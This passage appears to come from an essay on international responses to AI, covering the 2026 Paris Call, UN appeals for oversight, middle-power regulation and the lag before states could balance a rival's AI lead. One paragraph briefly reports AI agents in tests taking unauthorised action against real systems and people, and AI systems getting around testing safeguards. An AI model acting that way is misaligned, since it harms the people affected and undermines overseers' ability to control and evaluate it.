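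The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and notes that others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as additions, but only nine companies. It also added verification to the urgent priorities. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support outside evaluation where appropriate. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

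Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States had taken a lighter approach in September, when President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The article also reports that executives linked to Anthropic,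 OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed one.

National rules are similarly broad but weak. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on assessing risks, testing models, banning certain uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues also cite Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach, who argues that middle powers can do little to constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

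Regulation of this kind is not balancing, because a testing rule may prevent an accident but doesn't make France stronger relative to the United States or China. It might make France slightly weaker if it applies only to French companies. Ignoring the danger that an AI system could escape human control may be reckless, but it isn't underbalancing, because such a system is not a rival state. The American restrictions on chip exports to China, in force since 2022, come much closer to balancing, because they are meant to limit a rival's power. So does the European Union's plan of February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private money, though its aims were largely economic.

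These declarations do not show that governments were underbalancing against a rival's lead in AI. Most of the signatories are American allies that do not see the United States as an aggressor, and few could have changed the balance of computing power by themselves. The charge would be more serious against a state that had the means, feared the leader and still only signed declarations.

### Why the response could be faster than in the past

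A visible shock might push governments to act on AI, as the invasion of Ukraine pushed Germany to spend more on defence. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. The September appeal cited AI systems getting around testing safeguards. But a shock of this kind draws attention to accidents, and a rival's lead could grow through a company's unreleased models without any incident.

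Emergency powers could shorten the argument over how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an American crash programme would probably use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to obtain chips. Such laws determine who gets scarce chips first but can't increase the supply. A government whose opponents already call it illegitimate may also hesitate to use these powers.

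Governments could also use AI themselves. Pruet and colleagues write that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, so it might help officials notice a threat sooner. Using AI every day could also settle some doubts about what it can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general they interviewed, described decision makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". However, even with a good forecast, politicians would still have to decide whose taxes to raise, and most governments would rely on foreign companies for the AI. Segal warns that such companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation.

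These advantages would mostly shorten the early stages of a response. Norland's four stages took six months each, for a total decision lag of 24 months. If better forecasts and emergency powers cut recognition and agreement to one month each, the lag falls to 14 months. If a rival's advantage doubles every six months, it would then grow about fivefold before Norland's response took effect, instead of 16-fold. Most of the remaining delay would come from building data centres and training people to use them.
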